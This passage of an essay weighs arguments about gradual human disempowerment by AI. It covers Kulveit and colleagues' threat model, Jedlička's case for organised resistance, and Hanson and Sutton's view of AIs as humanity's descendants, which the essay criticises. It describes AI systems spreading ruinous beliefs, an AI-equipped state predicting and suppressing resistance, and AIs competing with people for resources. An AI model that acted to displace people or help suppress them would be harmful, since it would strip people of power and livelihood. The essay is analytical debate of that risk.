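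Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to ideas. A belief that ruined the people who held it used to be able to spread only so far, because it needed living people to pass it on. If AI systems can carry and spread beliefs, that limit disappears.

This mechanism is a better reason for worry than the sequence of eras, because it explains why earlier changes turned out tolerably for many people and why the next one might not. One weak point is that the people in it do so little. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the paper treats people as onlookers and includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. People have repeatedly organised to resist disruptive technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently,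 Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

He overstates the first point, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether states or culture could restrain the economy, and they give reasons to doubt it. But they do say little about organised resistance, beyond suggesting that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress it.

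Jedlička's own examples also give limited comfort, since he admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If a studio could make its programmes without writers, it could wait out their strike. Resistance is therefore much more likely to succeed while firms and governments still need people than afterwards. The disagreement is ultimately about whether people will act in time. Jedlička usefully suggests that the mere *expectation* of very powerful AI may cause serious social conflict before such AI exists. If so, people might revolt while firms and governments still needed them.

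He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government keeps tighter control of AI, so he expects outcomes to differ by region. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a state that kept people in charge would fall behind its rivals. It might, but the thousand firms also fell behind for years before they lost anything. A slower region would be in danger if its rivals could attack it or buy up the resources it needed. Otherwise, it might last a long time, as the Baltic foragers did beside herders and farmers.

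### AIs as descendants

Hanson and Sutton reply that if AIs are our descendants, succession continues our lineage rather than ending it, and we have less to regret. Hanson told Info-Tech that values have changed so much over history that he doesn't ask the future to share his. He wants it to contain a great many beings who find their lives about as worthwhile as people have found theirs. Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

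Whether AIs are descendants of people depends on what one traces, as it did for farmers and their teachers. An em has no biological parents, but it copies the structure of a particular person's brain, so it may resemble that person more closely than any child could. A language model is more like a pupil, because it learns from what millions of people wrote. It descends from all of them if we trace knowledge from teacher to pupil, but from nobody if we trace people, as we must when asking what happened to the foragers. Its makers are not its ancestors just because they made it, any more than engineers are the ancestors of the bridges they build.

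Sutton's own views make his case harder to defend. He describes the arrival of AI as a change from beings that replicate to beings that somebody designs, and says future AIs may not replicate at all. He also thinks language models are a mistake because they imitate people, and expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake these models. The successors he has in mind would therefore inherit less from humanity than today's chatbots do.

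He might answer that kinship was never only a matter of copying. Parents who adopt choose to make a child theirs, and nobody thinks the relationship is less real for it. That's fair, but the choice makes them a family because they and the child go on to look after each other. Calling an AI system our offspring doesn't make it care about us.

Patel objected that kinship would not settle the matter. Nazis were human, he said, but anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would hesitate to hand over power to them. He suggested thinking like parents who don't plan their children's careers but do try to give them good values. Sutton doubted that there are universal values everyone could agree on, and warned against feeling entitled to a good future just because we were here first. But he agreed that it was important for change to be voluntary. That is difficult to combine with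 his claim that succession is inevitable, because even if people could choose whether to become augmented humans, those who declined would still have to live in a world that someone else ran.

The reply also leaves out most of what matters to people alive at the time. A forager whose grandchildren took up farming could be glad for them, and they could bring her grain. But AIs would arrive within the lifetimes of a couple today and their two young children, and would compete with the whole family for electricity or land if either ran short. Telling the parents that AIs are also humanity's descendants would not protect their children from that competition.

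Hanson could say that this proves too much. Every generation grows old among younger people with strange values who end up running everything, and we don't call it a catastrophe. This is a good answer to somebody who simply wants the future to keep today's customs, but a poor one to somebody who expects to lose her home, because the young don't usually evict the old. The property laws that Hanson relies on to protect human owners would work equally well if ems were not our descendants.
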